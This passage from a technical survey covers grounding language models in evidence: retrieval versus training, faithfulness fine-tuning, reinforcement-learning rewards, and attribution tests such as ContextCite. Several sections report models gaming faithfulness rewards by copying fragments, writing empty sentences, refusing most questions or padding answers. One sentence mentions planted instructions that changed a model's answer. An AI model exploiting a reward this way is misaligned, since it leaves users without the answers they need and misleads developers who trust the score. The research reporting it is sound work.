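One biography per person, rather than five, was sometimes enough. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with varied biographies to the training data, accuracy on questions about people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. Mixing questions about half the people into the original training also worked, and accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with just one biography per person.

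These models are small and their training data is artificial, but this also makes the result clear. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapted the same biographies because no fact in them can be inferred from another, and it cites evidence that small models trained on the biographies store facts in much the same way as large ones.

### Training compared with retrieval

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared retrieving passages from Wikipedia with continued pretraining on the same passages. It tested models on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Guessing would score 25%.

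| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Trained on the passages | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Trained on the passages with ten paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Original model with retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Trained with paraphrases, plus retrieval | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Retrieval was much more accurate than training, and it worked less well when the model had also been trained on the new facts. The test favored retrieval because GPT-4 had written each question from one of the stored passages. Training might also have done better with more than ten paraphrases, since accuracy rose with each one that Ovadia and colleagues added.

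In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to expand 265 articles and short books from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. Their method, EntiGraph, lists the entities in a document, such as people, places and ideas, then prompts GPT-4 to discuss how each pair and each group of three relate in that document. A document with 30 entities gives 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so the method produces far more variety than paraphrasing. It can state connections that the original leaves for the reader to work out, but it adds no new information.

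On 4,609 four-choice questions about these texts, Llama 3 8B scored 39.49% before training and 56.22% after it. The original model scored 60.35% with retrieval, so training gave about 80% of the improvement that retrieval did. The trained model with retrieval scored 62.60%. Training on the original texts alone lowered the score, and training on simple paraphrases helped less than EntiGraph. Yang and colleagues also asked the models to summarize the texts without seeing them. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original texts made many more false claims, while the EntiGraph model made only slightly more.

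By 2026, training had overtaken retrieval on some tests of this kind. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found that training on synthetic documents alone or synthetic questions alone stopped improving the model before it matched retrieval. Training on an equal mixture of the two kept improving it up to 700 million tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.0% on Yang and colleagues' questions, about 1.7 points above retrieval (a relative gain of 2.6%). Questions about unrelated medical records also helped when mixed with documents about the stories. This suggests that the questions help partly by teaching the model how to recall facts, as mixed training did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

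Han and colleagues then had the document writer focus on a different question each time, which made the documents more varied. With this change, training beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and subject, covering stories, medical records and company finances. The average relative gain was again only 2.6%, but using the trained models with retrieval raised it to 9.1%. Ovadia and colleagues had found that training made retrieval worse, so the amount and variety of the training text probably determine whether combining the two methods helps.

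This training takes a lot of text. Han and colleagues estimate that a model with 14 billion parameters needs 102 times as many synthetic tokens as the original documents contain to match retrieval, and one with 1.7 billion needs 813 times as many. Newer methods may need less. With *DKL* (September 2026), increasing the number of synthetic questions eightfold improved performance by only 2.24%, compared with more than 10% for a rival method, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the smaller set.

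### Choosing between them

Retrieval is the better starting point for most systems. It works without training, and a reader can check a reply against the retrieved passage. Training becomes attractive when a system has to answer a very large number of questions from a fairly small, stable collection of documents.

By a rough calculation, that number can exceed one million. Suppose retrieval adds 2,000 tokens to each prompt. Yang and colleagues trained on their 455 million tokens twice, and training takes about three times as much computation per token as reading a prompt. Their training run therefore took as much computation as reading the extra passages for about 1.4 million questions, not counting the computation GPT-4 used to write the text.

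*Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) recommends training a model on its subject and then adding retrieval, because the model's own knowledge stays fixed after its last update. A fact trained into the weights can go out of date and conflict with newer retrieved text. *FineTuneBench* notes that models do not reliably follow the retrieved text in such cases. Training on the stable parts of a subject and leaving prices, job titles and other changing details to retrieval is therefore safer.

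| | Retrieve evidence for each query | Train facts into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Facts change often | Replace the document, and the next search can find the new version | Train again after each change, and check that the old answer has gone |
| Readers need citations | The system can show the passage, but someone still has to check that it supports the claim | The model has no passage to show |
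| Cost per query | A search and a longer prompt every time | A short prompt, but a high cost before the first query |
| Privacy | The system can check a user's permissions before it searches, but whoever hosts the model sees the passages | Anyone who can query the model may be able to extract the facts |
| Removing a fact | Delete the document and its entry in the search index | Retrain from an earlier copy of the model without that fact, or discard the adapter that holds it |

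## Fine-tuning the model to stay with its evidence

Fine-tuning can also teach a model how to treat the evidence in its context window. The simplest method is to collect conversations in which people based their replies on evidence, then train the model to predict those replies. If people added opinions or facts that weren't in the evidence, the model learns to do the same.

### What people wrote in Wizard of Wikipedia

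Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, checked how often people had done this in *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Two linguists read 200 replies from the training set and compared each one with the Wikipedia sentence that the wizard had selected. They sorted the replies into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
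| Supported | The sentence supports everything in the reply | 24.1% |
| Uncooperative | The sentence supports the reply, but the reply ignores or misleads the other speaker | 8.5% |
| Partly unsupported | The reply mixes supported and unsupported content | 42.3% |
| Wholly unsupported | The sentence supports none of the content | 19.7% |
| Generic | The reply has no factual content, as in "Sounds good" | 5.3% |

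The linguists found some unsupported content in 62.0% of their 200 replies. Four trained crowd workers then labelled 4,000 replies and found it in 74.4%. The linguists' small sample gives their figure a margin of error of about seven points, which is not enough to explain the whole difference. The crowd workers probably applied the label more freely. They also agreed with one another less often than the linguists did.

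The labels count opinions, feelings and personal experiences as unsupported, along with true facts missing from the selected sentence, so neither figure means that people stated falsehoods in most of their replies. In one conversation, the evidence was about time-travel stories, and the wizard named a Harry Potter film as a favourite example. Such personal remarks made up 50.9% of the unsupported replies. Leaving them out would reduce the 62.0% to roughly 30%, and much of that is extra facts, whether true or false.

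Personal remarks still matter for training because a model can learn to write similar ones. A wizard who says their grandfather went to an Elvis concert may well be telling the truth, but the same claim from a model would be false, since a model has no grandfather.

### What GPT-2 learned from these replies

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the dataset. The linguists labelled 200 of its replies to test conversations and found unsupported content in 81.2% of them. DoHA, a BART-based system that processes the evidence and the conversation separately, did somewhat better at 68.5%.

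Hallucination was more common in GPT-2's replies than in the human replies, at 81.2% against 62.0%. The paper's text describes this 19.2-point increase as a rise in "full" hallucination, but its table shows that it is the rise in the overall rate. Wholly unsupported replies rose far more, from 19.7% to 66.0%, while partly unsupported ones fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. People tended to mix the evidence with chat, whereas GPT-2 often left the evidence out altogether. For example, when given a definition of cinematography, it claimed to be studying the subject and to have 15 years of experience in photography.

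The comparison is approximate because the human replies came from the training set and GPT-2's from the test set, but the rise is too large to be due to chance. It is less clear why GPT-2 did worse than the people it imitated. Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes without testing them. One is that GPT-2 always continued a human's words during training but has to continue its own when it replies, so an early departure from the evidence can lead to more.

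### Control codes

In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) trained a model on such mixed data without collecting new replies. They labelled every training reply automatically so that the model could learn to tell the different kinds apart.

Each reply received three labels. The first recorded whether it used first-person words such as "I" and "my", as 44% of the training replies did. The second rated the reply's word overlap with the evidence as high, medium or low. The third recorded whether the evidence entailed the reply, meaning that the reply must be true if the evidence is. A classifier judged that the evidence entailed only 23% of the replies.

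The labels became special tokens, called control codes, at the start of the model's input. Training was otherwise ordinary next-token prediction. A new reply can't be labeled before it is written, so the system always supplies the codes for no first person, high overlap and entailment. The model then produces the sort of reply that followed those codes in training.

Rashkin and colleagues also tried resampling, in which the system generates a reply, checks it against the same three measures and tries again if the reply fails, up to ten times. The table shows the results on familiar topics. The human ratings run from 1 to 5 and cover 100 replies from each version of T5, with three raters per reply.

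| | GPT-2: replies classed as entailed | T5: replies classed as entailed | T5: faithfulness, rated by people | T5: relevance, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 34.2% | 45.1% | 3.66 | 4.84 |
| Resampling only | 71.4% | 74.7% | 4.14 | 4.77 |
| Control codes only | 73.8% | 89.0% | 4.64 | 4.66 |
| Both | 93.9% | 94.0% | 4.42 | 4.82 |

Resampling works better with control codes because ten tries are not always enough. If 12% of a model's replies pass all three checks, ten independent tries will produce at least one passing reply about 72% of the time. If 30% pass, the chance rises to 97%.

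The entailment scores are biased in favour of both methods, because the classifier that scores the replies also labelled the training data and chose which samples to keep. The human ratings are a fairer test, and they confirm that control codes made T5 more faithful. Adding resampling to the codes raised T5's entailment score by five points, but people rated its replies slightly less faithful. Nobody rated GPT-2's replies in this study, so its score of 93.9% has not been checked independently.

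Word overlap can also be high when a claim is wrong. In one conversation, the user asked whether the boxer George Foreman had invented the grill named after him. According to the evidence, Michael Boehm invented it. GPT-2 with control codes answered, "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois".

The improvement did not depend on the codes. Rashkin and colleagues also trained T5 on only the roughly 12,000 of 73,571 replies that passed all three checks. The classifier labeled 91.9% of this model's replies as entailed, slightly more than with the codes alone. The advantage of codes is that a developer can change them to make the same model chat in other styles.

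### Faithful replies that ignore the conversation

Dziri and colleagues built their own version of GPT-2 with control codes, in consultation with Rashkin's team. The linguists labelled its replies too. The categories in this table leave out generic replies.

| | Unsupported content | Supported but uncooperative | Supported and cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 62.0% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
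| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 7.1% | 12.7% |
| GPT-2 with control codes | 36.0% | 42.0% | 19.5% |

The control codes more than halved the rate of unsupported content, but most of the supported replies were poor conversation. Many copied much or all of the evidence without adapting it to what the user had written. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user who had just heard about unicycling remarked that they had no sense of balance. GPT-2 with the codes replied with a sentence from the evidence about unicycles being used for activities similar to mountain biking.

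A model can easily satisfy all three codes by copying an encyclopedia sentence, which entails itself, overlaps with itself completely and rarely contains "I". The share of replies that were both supported and cooperative rose from 11.7% to 19.5%, a much smaller improvement than one would expect from the fall in unsupported content.

### Rewriting the training data

Another remedy is to correct the human replies before training. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) had ten trained crowd workers edit 5,649 conversations from *Wizard of Wikipedia*. The workers replaced unsupported content with information from the selected sentence, which they had to paraphrase rather than copy. They also rewrote generic and uncooperative replies. If the sentence did not answer the user's question, the workers had to say so in the new reply and offer something relevant from the evidence.

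In one conversation, a user who was afraid of sharks asked whether the wizard surfed. In the original reply, the wizard claimed to love surfing. In the edited one, it explains that a bot can't surf, sympathises about the sharks and describes what surfers do. The workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies. They also edited 28.1% of the users' messages, because changing a reply sometimes left the user's next message out of place.

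New annotators checked 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% faithful. In the original dataset, the workers had judged only 20.9% faithful.

An automatic critic marked 60.1% of GPT-2's replies as unfaithful after training on the original conversations, compared with 5.8% after training on the cleaner FaithDial data. For T5, the rate fell from 46.5% to 4.3%.

These rates are too optimistic. The critic is a classifier trained on the same dataset. Its bad examples were unsupported original replies, and its good examples were mostly edited replies. It may therefore be judging replies partly by the editors' style, which the models had also learned. When people judged 200 replies from each version of T5, the rate of unfaithful replies fell from 55.8% to 23.2%. That is still a substantial improvement, but people found unfaithful content about five times as often as the critic did.

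Training on the edited data made T5 more cooperative in conversation, raising its average rating from 2.97 to 3.63 on a scale of 1 to 4. T5 trained on the original data with control codes scored only 1.97. Adding the codes to training on FaithDial slightly lowered the share of unfaithful replies, to 20.8%, but cooperativeness fell to 2.55.

The best version of T5 also learned from bad replies. To make them, Dziri and colleagues swapped verbs or names in the evidence and had another model write replies from the altered text. They then trained T5 to make its internal vector for the conversation and evidence closer to the vector for the faithful reply than to the vectors for up to eight bad ones. Human raters judged 19.9% of its replies unfaithful and gave it 3.79 for cooperativeness.

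Some of the benefit carried over to conversations unlike those in FaithDial. On a dataset of conversations about films, T5 trained on FaithDial wrote unfaithful replies 48.4% of the time, compared with 68.4% for T5 trained on that dataset's own replies. But cleaner examples remove only one cause of unsupported claims, and no model came close to the 94.4% faithfulness of the edited training data.

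### From imitation to rewards

A model trained to imitate human replies never learns from its own mistakes. Preference training and reinforcement learning address this by comparing or scoring model-generated replies.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt $x$, one chosen, $y_c$, and one rejected, $y_r$. For faithfulness, the chosen reply could be the one with fewer unsupported claims. Training minimises

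$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\Big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a fixed copy from before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ limits how far the model moves from that copy. The loss falls when the chosen reply gains more probability than the rejected one.

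Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works with fresh samples instead of fixed pairs. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a program gives each a reward $R_i$. The update depends on how the answer compares with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Everything therefore depends on the reward, and faithfulness is hard to score automatically.

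### Rewards from questions with known answers

One solution is to train on short questions whose answers a program can check. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 such questions from Wikidata triples and had GPT-4o write a passage for each. In some passages, they replaced the true answer with a false one, so the model could succeed only by following the passage instead of its parametric knowledge.

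Their system, CANOE, asks the model for some reasoning, a long answer and then a short one. The reward is the sum of three scores, each 0 or 1:

$$R=R_{\text{short}}+R_{\text{long}}+R_{\text{format}}$$

The first score checks that the short answer matches the known one. The second tests the long answer indirectly. The program replaces the original passage with the long answer and asks the model the question again, and the long answer earns a point if the model can still find the correct short answer. The last score checks the layout.

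After this training, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 74.6% on FaithEval, a test with evidence that contradicts common knowledge. GPT-4o scored 47.5%. On a news summarisation task, an automatic checker found 74.4% of Llama's summaries fully supported, up from 64.2% before the training.

When rewarded only for short answers, the model learned to copy fragments of the passage, even when the task called for full sentences. GPT-4o rated its long answers 23.5, compared with 64.3 before training and 79.7 for the full system. Adding a score for long answers prevented the copying, but the reward still doesn't penalise a long answer that leads to the right short answer while making unsupported claims about something else.

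### How models exploit a reward for supported sentences

A more direct reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the evidence supports. If a checker gives sentence $y_s$ a probability $g(y_s,P)$ of being supported by the passages $P$, and $\kappa$ is the threshold for counting it, the reward for an answer of $n$ sentences is

$$R(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g(y_s,P)\ge\kappa\big]$$

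Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show in *Copying Is Not Grounding* why this reward encourages copying. Suppose the checker accepts 95% of the sentences that a model copies and 80% of those it writes itself. Increasing the share of copied sentences from 30% to 80% then raises the expected reward from 0.845 to 0.92, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable. In their tests on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, the checker rejected Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences 3.7 times as often as its copied ones.

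They then trained the model on this reward, both alone and with two common safeguards. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour, and a copy penalty subtracts points for copied words. In the table, an empty sentence is one that follows from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column gives the score for including the expected short answers.

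| Training | Reward | Words copied | Average length | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Reward alone (GRPO) | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
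| Preference pairs (DPO) | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 words | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

The reward rose in all four runs, but the answers became less informative. With the reward alone, the model produced short copied fragments. Adding a copy penalty stopped the copying, but the model then refused to answer most questions. A developer who looked only at the faithfulness score would have counted all four runs as successes.

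Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had encountered a related problem when they rewarded a model for factual claims. The model answered without supplied evidence, and a program searched the web to check each claim. When they asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, nearly all its claims were true, but few were about him. It identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

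Their reward for an answer with $T$ claims, $F$ of them supported, adds terms for detail and relevance:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

A language model judges whether the answer is better, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weight of each term. With only the first term, the share of supported claims in Llama 3.1 8B's answers rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but GPT-4o preferred these answers to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a reward for detail raised the share of supported claims to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. With rewards for accuracy and relevance but not detail, 68.1% of claims were supported and GPT-4o preferred the new answers in 54.4% of comparisons.

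DPO reached almost the same accuracy, 67.8%, but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons. Even with the best of these rewards, nearly a third of the claims lacked support. Chen and colleagues had no human judges check the results, because of the cost.

### Rewarding sentences that the model writes itself

Pham and colleagues changed the reward so that the shortcuts earn nothing. Their method, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately:

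$$r_s=\mathbf{1}[\text{not copied}]\times\mathbf{1}[\text{not empty}]\times\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words taken from the passages. A sentence that passes the first two tests scores 0.26 if $p$ is 0.6 and 0.85 if $p$ is 0.9, which rewards the model for writing sentences with a higher $p$.

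They also trained the model with Authored-Sentence Credit, which compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers to that question, so a copied, empty or unsupported sentence always ranks last. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same update, so a copied sentence benefits from the good ones around it.

This training was tested on four small models and five sets of questions. Among the sentences the models wrote themselves, it reduced the share that an automatic judge found unsupported by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported sentences by a median of 46%. The average rate of unsupported sentences fell from 4.65% to 2.87% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 17.87% to 10.89% for Llama 3.1 8B.

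Human annotators checked Llama's answers to 250 questions and found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%. The improvement is therefore real, but about a quarter of the sentences were still unsupported. Annotators also preferred the new answers in 22 of 75 comparisons and the original ones in 12, with the rest tied, but this difference could be due to chance.

The method has a drawback when the passages do not answer the question. It rewards only supported sentences, so a model earns no reward for saying that the evidence is missing. On average, Qwen3.5-9B's refusals fell from 4.94% to 0.22%, and the automatic judge preferred the original model's refusals when the passages had no answer. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals.

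### Copying on purpose

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to copy more from the evidence. They had noticed that, among six models answering the same questions, those that copied more made fewer unsupported claims. Readers can also check a quotation against its source more easily than a paraphrase.

They prompted models to build answers from the evidence by reordering its sentences, adding short links between them, or revising a draft until it copied enough from the evidence. They filtered these answers for faithfulness, relevance and fluency, then used them as the preferred replies in DPO. Trained on only 365 questions, Llama 3 8B scored 92.8% on FaithEval, against 80.2% for the best rival method, which had used 18,000 examples.

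The FaithEval comparison is not quite fair because 241 of the 365 questions came from FaithEval, though Long and colleagues left those out of the test. Their model had no such advantage on ConFiQA, another set of questions with altered facts. It scored 83.6% on the simplest ConFiQA questions, compared with 74.4% for the best other method not trained on ConFiQA.

Both tests mainly show whether a model accepts evidence that contradicts what it learned in pretraining. They don't show whether it can combine several passages into a useful explanation, the task on which Pham and colleagues found that copying did harm. Training a model to quote makes more sense for a system that looks up contract clauses or drug warnings than for one that has to explain them to a particular person.

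### Reasoning steps and long documents

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can depart from the evidence even when the answer is right. Rewarding only correct answers then reinforces the unsupported steps too, as *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found with small models. *GRACE* (2026) reports the same effect in Qwen3 1.7B. Training on answer accuracy improved the model's answers but lowered the average faithfulness of its reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised average faithfulness to 74.6.

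Scoring faithfulness usually requires a second model as judge, and a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) therefore combines two rewards, one for answers that a judge model finds supported by the context and one for answers that match known answers. Without any training on FaithEval, a model trained with both rewards did better on it than one trained with known answers alone, but was slightly less accurate on other questions.

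Judges also become less reliable as the evidence gets longer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model with a judge that checks every claim in a long answer against the document and also rewards following the user's instructions. The training supplements the judge with tasks built from databases, particularly for contexts of more than 32,000 tokens. A program runs a query to get the correct answer, then writes the facts behind it into documents along with distracting material. The reward for these tasks needs no judge, but it only works for questions that a database query can answer, which excludes most summaries and explanations.

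## Testing whether the text depends on the evidence

Suppose a model receives a passage that contains Thierry Henry's year of birth, answers "1977" and cites the passage. The answer is correct and the citation supports it, but the model may have learned the year in pretraining, in which case it would have given the same answer without the passage. This matters when the evidence changes. If a company updates a price in its documents, a model that relies on what it learned in pretraining may go on giving the old price.

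Accuracy is a poor guide to where an answer came from. Lee and colleagues compared two 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, one only pretrained and the other further trained for chat. On questions with a definite answer, 81.6% of the pretrained model's replies and 84.8% of the chat model's contained the correct answer. They also split the replies into short statements of one fact each, and scored how fully the replies used the necessary facts and how well they kept to the evidence. The pretrained model scored 26.1 out of 100, against 55.9 for the chat model, and tended to write long replies that mixed the evidence with knowledge stored in its parameters.

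Even a reply that matches the evidence exactly could have come from the model's weights. Comparing the reply with the evidence cannot rule this out, so stronger tests change the evidence and check whether the reply changes too.

### Word overlap

The quickest test counts shared words. Knowledge F1, which Shuster and colleagues introduced, measures the overlap between a model's reply and the Wikipedia sentence that the human wizard relied on. If the reply has $|r|$ words, the sentence has $|k|$ words and they have $m$ words in common, then

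$$\text{Knowledge F1}=\frac{2m}{|r|+|k|}$$

They calculated it for BART on *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversations about familiar topics, along with ordinary F1.

| Evidence given to BART | Knowledge F1 | F1 with the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 21.0 |
| Five retrieved passages | 26.0 | 22.5 |
| The sentence the wizard used | 61.2 | 39.1 |

BART scores 17.7 without any evidence because two texts on the same subject always share some words. Retrieval raised Knowledge F1 by 8.3 points but ordinary F1 by only 1.5, which is good evidence that the passages affected the replies on average. When given the right sentence, BART reused far more of it than people did (human replies had a Knowledge F1 of 35.9), so a very high score may be a sign of copying.

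The score is of little use for judging a single reply. If the evidence is the sentence "Thierry Henry was born in 1977", the false reply "Thierry Henry was born in 1931" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the true reply "His birth year is 1977" shares one word and scores 0.18. A shared word also doesn't have to come from the evidence, since a model that had already learned the year would use it too.

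### Removing the evidence

A better test runs the model twice on the same reply, with and without the evidence $E$. The model doesn't write anything new. It only assigns probabilities to the words $y$ that it wrote the first time, given the question $q$:

$$\Delta(y)=\log p(y\mid q,E)-\log p(y\mid q)$$

Suppose the passage gives Henry's birth year and country but not his position on the field, and the model's reply mentions all three. The probabilities might be:

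| Word in the reply | With the passage | Without it | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| France | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| striker | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |

The year depends heavily on the passage, while the position evidently came from the model's weights. The differences for the three words add up to 0.93, which would make the whole reply look well grounded, so it is better to test each claim separately.

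"France" is harder to interpret. The model could have produced the word without the passage, but it may still have taken it from there. A difference near zero can mean either that the model didn't use the evidence or that the evidence repeated something the model could already predict. A positive difference can also mislead because, as with perplexity, a passage on the right subject can make the model more likely to produce a claim without supporting that claim.

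The size of the difference also depends on the starting point. A word with a probability of 0.94 without the passage can gain at most 0.06 in log-probability. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, correct for this by dividing the change in probability by the largest change possible:

$$\Delta P=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p_E-p_0}{1-p_0} & \text{if } p_E\ge p_0\\[2ex]\dfrac{p_E-p_0}{p_0} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

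Here $p_0$ is the probability without the evidence and $p_E$ the probability with it. "1977" now scores 0.86 and "France" 0.17. (Some decoding methods use the same contrast to choose words while the model is writing.)

### Tracing a claim to particular sentences

To find which sentences in a prompt led to a claim, a developer can remove one sentence at a time and measure how far the claim's log-probability falls. This takes a separate run for every sentence, and a prompt may contain a hundred. The method also misses repeated information. If two sentences give a person's birth year, removing either one changes little because the other is still there.

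Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences instead, with each sentence having an even chance of staying in. For each shortened context, they measure the probability $p$ that the model gives to its original claim. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

The value $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $b$ is a constant, and the weight $w_i$ estimates how much that sentence contributed. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a claim usually depends on only a few sentences, and this keeps the number of runs low. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

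For any two sentences, about a quarter of the random sets leave out both, so the weights can reflect some of the effect of repeated information, but a plain sum cannot represent that effect exactly.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the weights by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring the fall in log-probability. On two sets of questions and one of news summaries, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives, including methods based on text similarity or the model's own attention weights. The attention method did nearly as well with Llama 3 8B but badly with Phi-3-mini, another small model, so the words a model attends to most are not a reliable guide to what it used.

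A sentence in the context can lead the model to make a claim that the sentence doesn't support, for example when the model misinterprets it. A search for supporting sentences would then find nothing, while ContextCite would point to the misinterpreted sentence. ContextCite can also expose malicious text. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the context that changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. If no sentence has much influence, the claim may have come from the weights alone, or the fact may be in both the weights and the context.

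### Replacing a fact with a false one

Replacement can separate these two possibilities. A tester creates a knowledge conflict by changing 1977 to 1979 throughout the evidence, then asks the question again. If the model answers 1979, it almost certainly took the year from the passage, whereas 1977 came from its weights. This is the strongest of the four tests because the two sources give different answers. However, it only shows which source determines the answer when they disagree, and a model may draw on both when they agree.

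Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, ran this kind of test on the smallest GPT-2. They wrote 10,000 prompts that make a false statement and then begin the same sentence again, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 assigned the false word (here "Google") a higher probability than the true one ("Apple") in 96% of cases.

GPT-2's output seems to depend very strongly on the evidence here. But the prompts make copying easy, since "Redefine" cues the model to use a new fact and the second sentence repeats the first verbatim.

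### How GPT-2 copies, and what holds it back

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At every token, a head weights the tokens so far, collects information from those with the highest weights, and adds it to the vector that the model uses to predict the next token. Some heads, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. When "iPhone was developed by" appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the word that followed it the first time, "Google", and raises that word's score.

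Ortu and colleagues measured each head's effect by converting its output into scores for the true and false words. Several heads in the later layers strongly favored the false word. Two others, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) and L11H10, also attend mainly to the false word but lower its score. On average, L10H7 lowered it by 1.13, which by itself would cut the word's probability relative to other words to about a third of its previous value ($e^{-1.13}\approx0.32$).

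The two heads therefore help the true answer mostly by suppressing the copied false word, not by recalling the fact. When Ortu and colleagues switched both heads off, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, the share rose to 50%. They found a similar pattern in Pythia 6.9B, a larger open model, where changing three heads raised the share of true answers from 30% to 50%.

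### What the replications found

Two replications from the University of Amsterdam confirmed the main results for GPT-2 and Pythia but limited what can be concluded from them. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 had not learned many of the facts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only sentences that the model completed correctly without the false statement, but the true word was its top prediction for just 5,179 of the 10,000. Dotsinski and colleagues applied this filter correctly and then varied the wording of the prompts. The table gives the true answers as a share of all true and false ones.

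| Prompt | True answers |
|---|---|
| "Redefine", then the same sentence again | 5.0% |
| "Fact Check", then the same sentence again | 3.4% |
| "Assess", then the same sentence again | 6.4% |
| "Redefine", then a question about the fact | 49.8% |

The word "Redefine" matters much less than the repetition. GPT-2 copied slightly more often after "Fact Check", but when the prompt asked "What company developed iPhone?", it copied in only about half of its answers. The 96% figure therefore largely measures how readily GPT-2 completes a repeated sentence.

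Strengthening the two heads also did less than it first seemed to. With the question format, it raised the share of true answers to 94.0%, but that share excludes about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts, for which GPT-2 gave neither the true nor the false word. GPT-2 gave the true word for 64% of all prompts.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, noticed that 62.3% of the original prompts contain the answer in the subject's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so GPT-2 can give the true answer by copying from the name. When they multiplied the heads' attention by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others.

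Another test used prompts in which the first sentence was true. Multiplying the attention of heads L10H7 and L11H10 by ten lowered the share of true answers to below 70%, which should not have happened if the heads worked specifically against false statements. These heads suppress copying in general, so a developer can't use them to separate true evidence from false.

Larger models may not have individual heads that affect the answer this strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head with a strong effect in favor of the false word. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favored the true word, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either many heads share the work in this model or the method of scoring heads misses the important ones.

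### Conflict tests on larger models

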